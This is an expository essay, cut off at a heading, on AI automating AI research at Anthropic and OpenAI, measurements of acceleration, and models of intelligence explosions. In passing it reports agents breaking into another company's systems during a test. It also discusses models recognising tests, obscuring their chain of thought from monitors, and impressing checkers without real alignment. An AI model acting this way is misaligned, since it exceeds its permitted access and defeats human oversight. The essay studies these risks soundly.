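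Anthropic argues that good judgment may matter less than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose research directions, each person could direct far more work than before. This is a reasonable case for more acceleration, but not for an intelligence explosion without people. Anthropic has already run into the limits of faster coding, as its staff now produce code faster than they can review it and have more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

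### How much of the work AI leads

In September Anthropic began publishing a regular series of figures with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company rates its research on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

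Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from 1% in March, Soni reports in the Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research in mid-2027 and reach near-full automation in late 2027, Mowshowitz reports. But AI presumably took over the easiest quarter of the work first. The trend would also have to continue from supervised work to unsupervised work, of which there has been none so far.

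Anthropic calls the index a prototype. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the company derives it from internal messages and documents, so it depends on what people wrote down. It also measures shares of work, and a quarter of the work may contribute much more or much less than a quarter of the progress.

Anthropic also reported how it supervises its agents, about 30,000 of which were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked each action beforehand and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in a month with over a billion decisions. A slower system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and only about 50 of those reached a person, so human supervision at this scale mostly means supervising the AI that supervises the agents.

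In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research, but 12% of the part that AI directed. Ord had expected AI to speed up capabilities more than safety. The 12% is weak evidence that safety research gets at least its share of the automation, since it covers only one week and computing power doesn't measure useful results.

### Agents at OpenAI

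OpenAI published its first detailed report on the subject on 6 September. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the human total. An agent that runs around the clock adds three agent-workdays per day, whether or not it makes progress.

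OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September. This means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. The intern is still far from that goal because it needs a lot of help. Over the preceding six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system.

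Some of the most convincing evidence is mundane. Traffic has fallen in the shared internal channel where OpenAI researchers ask other teams for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments noticed fewer visitors during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Agents seem to have removed much of the delay caused by waiting for help.

OpenAI's November update reports that, without human help, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. People still supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with every central idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2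 Astra, staff who worked on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said their own main idea had begun to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### From eight times the code to faster research

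More code and more running agents do not bring an equal increase in progress, because slower steps in the research process limit the overall pace. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half of them spent coding. If coding becomes eight times as fast and the other work takes as long as before, the project takes about five and a half weeks, so the researcher finishes 1.8 times as many projects. Coding is then only about a ninth of the work, and making it eight times faster again would save only about four more days.

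This example can't be quite right for Anthropic, though. If each project needed a fixed amount of code, researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most double their output of code, even if coding took no time. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much, so they must be writing much more code for each project. Most of the extra code is probably worth less than the code they would have written by hand.

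METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used a standard formula from economics to allow for this. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then

researcher's output = (amount of code)^0.5 × (amount of other work)^0.5

Eight times the code, with no change in other work, gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa then varied how easily code can make up for a shortage of other work, and the answer stayed between about 2.75 and 3.1 over a wide range. It changed little because the two unknowns, how well code substitutes for other work and how much faster coding became, offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have written eight times as much only if coding had become enormously faster, which would have freed a lot of their time for other work. A smaller speed-up would have been enough if code is a good substitute.

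The estimate depends more on the quality of the code. In an early-2025 trial, METR's volunteers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Kwa then allows for AI being less help with important code, and that would leave researchers producing only about twice as much as before. People may also be writing some code because it has become fun. The volunteers in the METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, which is another reason to distrust staff surveys. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

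Making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up a company's research by less than 2.5 times, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough rule from Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. With computing power held fixed, 2.5 times the labour gives about 1.7 times the pace, and doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the labour. Anthropic's eightfold figure could therefore be correct even if AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research.

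### Whether models are improving faster

The most direct test of acceleration is whether the models are improving faster. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic for its November report. On the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that this did not simply reflect faster growth in the company's training compute. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

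If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that pace by about 1.7. Kwa's central estimate gives the same figure. The match may be luck, since Kwa used code from the spring and a rule of thumb for computing power, but it makes METR's estimate look less surprising.

Staff gave a much higher figure in October, when those with the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. By Greenblatt's rule, this would make research nearly four times as fast, above METR's range of 1.3 to 3. METR considers the informal polls behind the productivity figure very weak evidence.

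OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a researcher who would give up at most 40% of the staff thinks the team would produce 60% as much without the agents. By that estimate, the agents make the team about 1.7 times as productive. This was a better question because people had less reason to exaggerate when they had to say what they would give up, although nobody actually had to give anything up.

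Outside Anthropic, there is little sign that model progress is accelerating. Epoch AI finds that the best public scores on the index have risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. OpenAI's measurements show a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. That is only about a sixth faster, although the running time of OpenAI's agents rose elevenfold between May and October. Research takes months to show up in a finished model, so the agents' autumn work may not have had its full effect yet.

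Sceptics offer other explanations for Anthropic's numbers. Naam argues that much of the company's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which is easier than leading because others have already shown what works. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about the computing used for training, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. It adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, on which AI improves fastest.

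AI does much of the work at both companies, and at Anthropic it has probably made models improve faster. Critics of the intelligence explosion can therefore no longer object, as they fairly could at the end of 2025, that nobody has seen AI improve AI in a sustained way. They can still object that no company has reported an AI that designs and trains its successor without people.

### What outsiders can check

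AI researchers were worried about the automation of AI research before most of the measurements existed. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025, and 20 of them called it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who see more of the evidence but may also have more reason to believe in what they are building. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. This has happened, at least for months at a time. Much of the acceleration METR found was in three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and had not released, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* explains.

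Nearly all the researchers favoured making companies disclose more, though they disagreed about regulatory limits. Lines of code and agent-hours are easy to disclose but reveal little about progress. It would be more useful to know how researchers divide their time, since they spend it on the tasks AI has not taken over. The split of spending between wages and computing would show whether AI is replacing people, although it would also shift if experiments merely got larger. Comparing the pace of safety research with that of capabilities research would show which one AI helps more. Counting AI's attempts to get round its supervisors would show whether people can still oversee the work.

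Companies would also have to let someone check the figures. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in METR's own report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a "road map" for going faster. If he is right, companies have the strongest reason to withhold the evidence that would best settle how much AI speeds up AI research.

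## August to October 2026: Why early measurements cannot show whether an explosion is coming

Even if the companies published all their figures, nobody could be sure what would happen next. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The pace might now settle at that level, or the doubling might be the start of an explosion. In an essay published through Forethought in August, Ord explains why such data cannot show which will happen. He worked out the conditions under which a self-improving system's ability would in theory become infinite, and they depend on parts of the growth curve that nobody has reached.

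### When growth becomes infinite

Let *A* be the ability of AI systems on some scale, and let *f*(*A*) be the rate at which ability rises once it has reached *A*. A small gain d*A* then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed. Adding up these times for every gain above the starting level *A*₀ gives the time until ability becomes infinite:

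*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, ability becomes infinite at a definite date. If the total has no limit, ability may grow enormously but is still finite on every date. (The rate also has to stay above zero throughout, or progress stops on the way.)

The table compares three rates. Ability starts at 2 in each case, and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *f*(*A*) is proportional to | First four doublings, in months | Ten doublings | A thousand doublings | Infinite? |
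|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | 1,000 years | Never |
| *A* log *A* | 12, 7, 5, 3.9 | 3.5 years | 10 years | Never |
| *A*² | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Just under 2 years | Just under 2 years | At 2 years |

With *A* log *A* growth, the kind Kurzweil argued for, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite.

The models forecasters use to estimate *r* have no such middle case, because they make the rate proportional to a power of *A*, and any exponent above 1 then leads to infinity in a finite time. (Ord calls this exponent *r*. In the earlier notation it is 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β does.) Ord points out that this result comes from the choice of formula, and that nobody has shown that AI research follows a power law. The rate would be *A* log *A*, for instance, if *A* were the number of AI researchers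 and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number because they learned a little from one another. He admits that this case is narrow, and that harder problems or duplicated work could easily upset it. It becomes much less narrow once the model allows for delays.

### A loop that takes time

These equations assume that each improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. In practice, developers first have to train, test and deploy the improved system. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the feedback gets louder in steps. In AI development, each step can last for months.

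Suppose first that the generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes, never changes. Ability is then finite at any given date, because the system has made a finite number of trips and each has added a finite amount. Growth can still be extremely fast. If each loop adds *A*² to an ability *A* that starts at 1, the next values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. With a three-month loop, ability would pass three million times its starting level in 15 months.

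Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for infinity when the generation time can change. Ability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if,

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains add up to an infinite total.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, so the gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite total, ability never rises by more than that total, even after infinitely many loops. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many loops finish before a certain date, and ability passes any given level before then.

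If the first loop takes 12 months and every later loop takes just as long, 100 loops take 100 years. If the *n*th loop takes 1/*n* as long as the first (12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on), 100 loops take about five years and more than 12,000 fit into ten, but the total time still grows without limit as loops are added. If each loop takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years.

Infinite growth doesn't require each loop to add more than the last. Each loop could add the same amount, or the *n*th could add 1/*n*, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... eventually exceeds any number. Gains that halve each time are too small, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2. Infinite growth in a finite time therefore depends mostly on shortening the loop, as in the simple version of Solomonoff's model, where each doubling of computing speed halves the wait for the next.

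The time that ability takes to double is a poor substitute for the generation time. In the example with the three-month loop, the doubling time shrinks towards zero because the gains get larger, but ability never becomes infinite. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, at least for pre-training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

The boundary between finite and infinite growth is not always the one that matters, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the *n*th loop takes 1/*n* as long as the first loop and multiplies ability by 2^*A*, where *A* is current ability. Ability never reaches infinity. In the second, the *n*th loop takes 1/*n*^1.01 as long and adds only 1/*n* to ability, but ability does reach infinity. If the first loop takes a year and ability starts at 1, ability in the first example is a number more than 600 digits long after about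 two years and one month. In the second, it is about 11.5 after ten years and reaches infinity after roughly a century.

### The course Ord expects

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking process might take decades, and better pre-training takes months. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But a scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so repeatedly improving it without changing the model would soon stop producing worthwhile gains.

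He therefore considers it plausible that progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the loops would get shorter and the growth rate would climb. Once the loops can't get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, then level off as ability approaches a ceiling.

Suppose each loop improves AI by 50%. The first takes 12 months, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The first nine loops take about 44 months. Someone who extrapolated from them would expect infinite improvement by month 48, but growth would instead settle at 50% a month, or about 130-fold a year. The first three years of data would not show where the minimum lies.

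The steady exponential depends on each loop bringing the same percentage gain. If the gains grew, progress would keep speeding up even after the loop reached its minimum length, and if they shrank, progress would slow down sooner. Ord finds equal gains plausible but has no measurements to support this.

He also doesn't assume that the ceiling is close to perfect reasoning. The best possible neural network on the best possible silicon chip might fall far below what physics allows, and missing training data or some weakness in the first AI could stop the process even earlier. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at quite different levels.

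None of this makes self-improvement safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. That would be an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, even without a mathematical singularity or any further acceleration. Showing that infinite growth is impossible therefore does very little to refute the proximity claim.

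### What a finite stretch of data can show

The condition for infinity depends on returns at every level of ability from the present one upwards, but researchers can only measure returns at levels already reached. Weak returns may later become strong, for example if AI that could only write code learns to choose experiments, and strong returns may just as easily weaken. Researchers therefore cannot use measured returns to confirm or rule out an explosion unless they assume something about how returns change at higher levels.

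Ord imagines an index of AI ability whose monthly growth rate is 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the index would be about 310 times its starting level after a year but would never become infinite, even though a rising growth rate looks like the start of a runaway. If the second reading were 15% instead, the three rates would be 30% divided by three, two and one, which lie exactly on a curve that becomes infinite a month after the last reading. An error of five percentage points in a single month would therefore be enough to confuse the two patterns.

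Errors matter most when the returns are close to the threshold. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to ability raised to a power, which is 1.05 in one world and 0.95 in another, and the first doubling takes 12 months in both. Three doublings then take 35 months in the first world and 37 in the second. Nobody measures AI ability well enough to detect that difference, yet ability becomes infinite after 29 years in the first world and never does in the second.

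METR's finding about Anthropic covers a limited period, and a pace that has doubled once is consistent with a runaway, the climbing phase of the course Ord expects, or a one-off speed-up. Even so, *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, reports that some prominent members of the AI safety community said the finding had made them feel physically ill. A few days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Mowshowitz thinks the resulting shift towards earlier forecasts was right, but asked why people were so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph.

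Sceptics rely on the same kind of evidence. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an economic model by Garicano and Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This difficulty makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. Ideas for computer chips also got harder to find during decades when the returns were well above the threshold.

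Ord accepts such estimates as evidence for an explosion when they put returns above the threshold, and as evidence against one when they put returns below it. He would add evidence about how the returns are changing and how far the loop can shorten. If Naam's estimate is right, an explosion would need a large change in how AI contributes to research. Someone who still expects an explosion should be able to describe that change.

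### Choosing what to measure

It also matters what *A* stands for. In models built around *r*, it usually means efficiency, which is fairly easy to measure. But the AIs in such a model become more numerous without becoming more intelligent, and Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He sees it as a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on raising their own intelligence whenever that was more useful.

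Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the same progress can be a straight line on one scale and an exponential on another, as with chess ratings. Measuring a quantity's logarithm instead of the quantity itself can change whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but not whether the quantity becomes infinite, because if a quantity grows past every limit, so does its logarithm.

Other changes of scale can create an infinity or remove one. Suppose an AI fails at one task in 100, later at one in 1,000, and finally at none. The average number of tasks per failure goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the success rate goes only from 99% to 99.9% to 100%. Similarly, the first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates.

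METR's time horizon resembles the number of tasks per failure. An infinite horizon would mean that an AI never failed at the kinds of task METR uses, whatever their length. Such an AI could still be bad at learning on the job, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity, and so fall well short of AGI. On Ord's analysis, the infinite time horizon that critics found in *AI 2027* was not absurd in itself, but it would not have meant that AI had matched people at everything, let alone become superintelligent.

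Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current methods produce excellent work in fields where a computer cannot check the answers.

### Two conditions instead of one

The October 2026 model by Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, separates having more AI researchers from having more capable ones. If a single number could represent all research labour, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and divides research into tasks instead. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on them. Efficiency improves when AI does the tasks better, as well as when it does them with less computing power.

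In the model, an explosion happens only if the AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and has enough computing power to run AI equal to 9,000 more. If the AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same computing power across more tasks, and its output can never exceed that of 10,000 researchers.

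To measure capability, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. How fast people's share of the work shrinks then depends on how research hours are divided between short and long tasks. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the work still left to people, so three doublings would leave less than 7% of it. This very fast rate rests on the 15 tasks longer than four hours that METR had timed people doing. The longest took 18.5 hours, whereas real research projects can last months.

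Efficiency is even harder to estimate. The relevant figure is how quickly the computing needed to *run* AI at a given standard falls, and there is little direct evidence on this. Tadepalli combined four estimates, giving half the weight to the first in the table and a sixth to each of the others, and compared the result with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold a year. The last column shows what each estimate implies on its own.

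| Evidence on efficiency | Improvement per year | Returns to research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for better hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |
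| All four combined | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |

A fall of about 6% would put the combined figure below the threshold of 1, while the estimate for capability is well above it. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and by itself prevented an explosion in 37% of them. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model predicts an explosion, while learning everything else would remove 24%.

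Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% of simulations that ended in an explosion as a probability, because the simulations drew their inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, some of which comes from different periods. The model also represents AI with better research judgment than the best people only as a gain in efficiency, so an explosion could be more likely than the simulations suggest.

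Ord's objection to power laws applies here too. Tadepalli assumes that a 1% improvement in technology always has the same percentage effect on efficiency and on the share of work left to people, however advanced AI becomes. The model also has no generation time, and as Tadepalli notes, the conditions for a lasting acceleration are then exactly the same as those for reaching infinity in finite time. With a minimum generation time, progress could keep accelerating without reaching infinity in finite time. Better measurements of efficiency would still be useful, because the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run affects how much research it can do, whatever the long-run shape of the curve.

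### Ord's odds, and what remains of forecasts based on *r*

Ord gives his own view in 80,000 Hours' interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded on 2 July, before METR's report and the autumn's results in mathematics. When Rob Wiblin asks whether recursive self-improvement will lead to an intelligence explosion, Ord says no, then corrects himself and says it is unlikely but credible enough to be one of the biggest issues in AI. He doubts that even instantaneous programming would change the dates much, because research also requires people to work out what to build, and some major breakthroughs may still be missing.

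When Wiblin asks about AI that could replace the full range of human research skills, Ord calls an explosion "quite plausible", though progress might instead flatten out. His scepticism is therefore mostly about whether AI will be able to do the research, which his theorem doesn't address. Evidence that AI could choose good research directions would answer much of that scepticism.

Toby Ord's median forecast for transformative AI, which he defines as AI able to take over the world and already doubling the pace of science, is 2038. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He also distinguishes intelligence from the ability to do a job. A system that became superintelligent in a data centre might resemble a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. It would lack the experience and relationships needed to run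 Apple, and Ord guesses that it could take between six months and twenty years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. An intelligence explosion could therefore come years before AGI, if AGI is defined as AI that can do nearly all intellectual work.

Ord's mathematics mainly undermines forecasts that run all the way to infinity, which hardly anyone believed literally. It affects much less the calculation by Chan and colleagues in which progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months, because their formula has to hold only while software improves about 370-fold. But their claim that any number of further doublings would be over by month 19 fails if there is a minimum generation time.

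Not knowing whether *r* is above or below the threshold also matters less over a few years than in the long run. Ten doublings take 8.6 years in the world with an exponent of 1.05 and 11.7 years in the one with 0.95, a modest difference for people making plans.

A more serious gap is that *r* describes how the pace changes but doesn't specify the pace itself. Two forecasters could agree on *r* while one expects the first doubling to take a week and the other a decade. Ord says in the interview that theory often helps little with this. He mentions that Davidson, after detailed work on the mathematics, settles on a rule of thumb of about five years of progress in one year, followed by a plateau. Ord calls the five years guesswork and thinks their effect would depend on the starting point. Compressing the last five years into one would have been very disruptive but would have left people with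 a fairly manageable technology. The next five might include the point where people lose control of it.

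## September to December 2026: How far ahead researchers can reason, and proposals to gain time

Whether researchers would foresee that point depends on how well they can predict what their next models will do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks they can't predict this reliably. In autumn 2026, he and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed ways to slow development to give people more time to learn.

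### Training runs with surprising results

AI developers write a fairly simple training procedure and run it on an enormous amount of computing power. Studying the resulting systems is therefore mostly an experimental science, as Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind*, an essay from 6 September. OpenAI's researchers try to make testable predictions, but their largest training runs are still experiments, and the results sometimes surprise them.

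Pachocki says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalization, which would explain how a model will behave in situations unlike those in its training, and that they probably can't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Without such a theory, they can't calculate what goals a training run will produce, and have to train the model and see. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had not foreseen this.

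Finished models' abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Current methods improve easily measured skills faster than others, and as a model surpasses people at more skills, its overall capability becomes harder to judge. For example, Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could do tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Pachocki adds that a system can become very dangerous without matching people at everything, so a developer who waits for clear proof of AGI may wait too long.

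In November Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, the text-prediction error that scaling laws describe. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 on the company's own code for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could reason usefully step by step, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability these models typically assigned to the correct token rose only from 37% to 47%.

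Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.7, where that probability would be 50%. He doesn't know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This is good evidence for the foresight claim about kinds of ability, but weaker evidence about timing, since developers did expect a lower loss to bring new abilities of some sort.

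### How much warning four doublings give

Surprises do less harm if researchers can study an early, weak form of each important ability. An AI that tries to deceive its developers but does it badly would be a useful precursor of one that does it well. Suppose such precursors appear four doublings of software quality before AGI. The table uses figures from the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The last column assumes that safety research comes in six-month projects, each depending on the results of the one before.

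| Pace of progress | Time from precursors to AGI | Projects that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, at 4.5 months per doubling | 18 months | 3 |
| Speeding up, starting when the precursors appear | 12.5 months | 2 |
| Speeding up, starting five doublings before they appear | just over 3 months | 0 |
| Ten times today's pace throughout | 1.8 months | 0 |

Four doublings is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real number. Finding precursors earlier would help, but less so when progress is accelerating. At a steady pace, eight doublings take 36 months, twice as long as four. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, eight take under 17 months, only about four months longer than four doublings.

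Researchers also have to notice the precursors and persuade their colleagues that these matter. If that takes three months, a steady pace still leaves 15 months for research, but the third case leaves practically none. The abilities in Pachocki's list were impressive enough for people to notice quickly, but a tendency to behave differently when nobody is watching might take longer to notice.

### Learning from one generation to the next

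Many developers expect to learn enough from each generation of models to make the next one safe. They only have to predict a model slightly stronger than the one they have, probably trained in much the same way, rather than foresee AGI from far away. This is prosaic alignment with better models to experiment on, and it largely avoids the nearsightedness that Ord worried about.

Much of the progress so far has come from work on the models available at the time. Pachocki points out that training on people's ratings of answers, a method that made early AI assistants possible, began this way. He also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's larger models score lower for misaligned behavior on automated tests, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

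But larger models are also better at recognising tests, so a low score might mean that a model behaves well or that it recognised the test. Researchers who can't tell which could draw the wrong conclusion about one generation of models and apply it to the next.

One of their main ways of telling them apart is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI rewards the results of this reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. Pachocki says the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

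Small errors also compound. Suppose that what researchers learn from one generation of models has a 90% chance of holding for the next. If the errors are independent, it has only about a two in three chance of holding through four generations. Developers can correct mistakes they notice in time, so the approach works quite well while mistakes are visible and survivable. It works much less well against a fault that appears only once a model is capable enough to conceal it.

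### If AGI comes from a different design

All of this assumes that AGI will resemble today's models. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never become AGI, by which he means AI that could, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He expects AGI to use a very different learning algorithm, closer to the brain's.

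His best evidence is the brain. A fairly small genome specifies a single design, and people with that design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which natural selection had prepared them for. He argues that some reasonably simple algorithm for general intelligence must therefore exist, and neuroscientists have not yet worked out what it is.

Byrnes expects that getting from the first impressive results of such an algorithm to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. By his account, *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same step. Language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. By the time it could do intellectual work that language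 models can't, it would have overcome most of the obstacles, and surpassing humans would take little more than extra training. The takeoff would be fast without any recursive self-improvement, and a single training run might even take the system from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent.

If Byrnes is right, the four doublings in the example could happen during a single experiment, and studying language models teaches little about AGI. The precursors worth studying would be obscure programs that hardly anyone takes seriously. He therefore wants researchers to work out safety methods and test procedures now, and he studies brains because they are the closest existing thing to the system he expects.

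Readers on LessWrong raised several objections to *Foom & Doom 1*. One doubted that people would discover the brain's algorithm all at once, because even a simple idea can depend on many details. Another thought AGI was more likely to be a language model with missing parts added, in which case today's research would still apply to much of it. A third observed that several rival network designs now perform about as well as the transformer, which suggests most of the gains come from scale.

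Events have also counted against Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like programming libraries and search engines. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that had stayed unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, but Claude has since helped to prove it. Models that can do original mathematics might also help find the new design, which would make his scenario arrive sooner. Nobody can directly test his estimate of how little work would follow the discovery until someone makes that discovery.

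### Leaving the later research to AI

OpenAI plans to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment. One argument for this is that AI could speed up safety research as much as capabilities research. If both become ten times as fast, the four doublings take 1.8 months, but researchers can do 18 months of safety work at today's pace in that time, so no safety work is lost. Pachocki's doubts about human theorists also support the plan, since people may need stronger AI before they can understand how models generalize. The agents in Anthropic's safety project had already beaten two human researchers on a problem with a clear score.

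Safety research doesn't always come with a clear score, however. People would have to judge the work of an AI before they knew how to make such an AI trustworthy. Byrnes argues that an AI with no interest in solving the problem would at best try to impress the people who check its work, and people have often found mistaken ideas about alignment impressive. He also thinks that an AI capable of real alignment research would find it easier to invent superintelligence, since that mostly requires more trial and error. (He is talking about AI of the new design, but the worry applies to language models as well.)

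Pachocki accepts part of this. He expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but doubts that progress will be fast enough for pretraining to accelerate as much as it could. If safety research became only five times as fast while capabilities research became ten times as fast, the 1.8 months would contain nine months of safety work instead of 18. In a report published the same day as his essay, OpenAI said it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, as Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Kahn finds Pachocki's position somewhat circular, because his strongest reason for building much smarter AI soon is to defend people against other AI.

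The plan is most convincing for work that people can check, such as finding security holes or building better monitors and testing them on models with known faults. It is least convincing for deciding whether a new model has the right goals. A company could sensibly give the checkable work to AI and leave decisions about goals to people, but the pace of progress would then depend on how quickly people could make those decisions.

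### Reports from the companies and evaluators inside them

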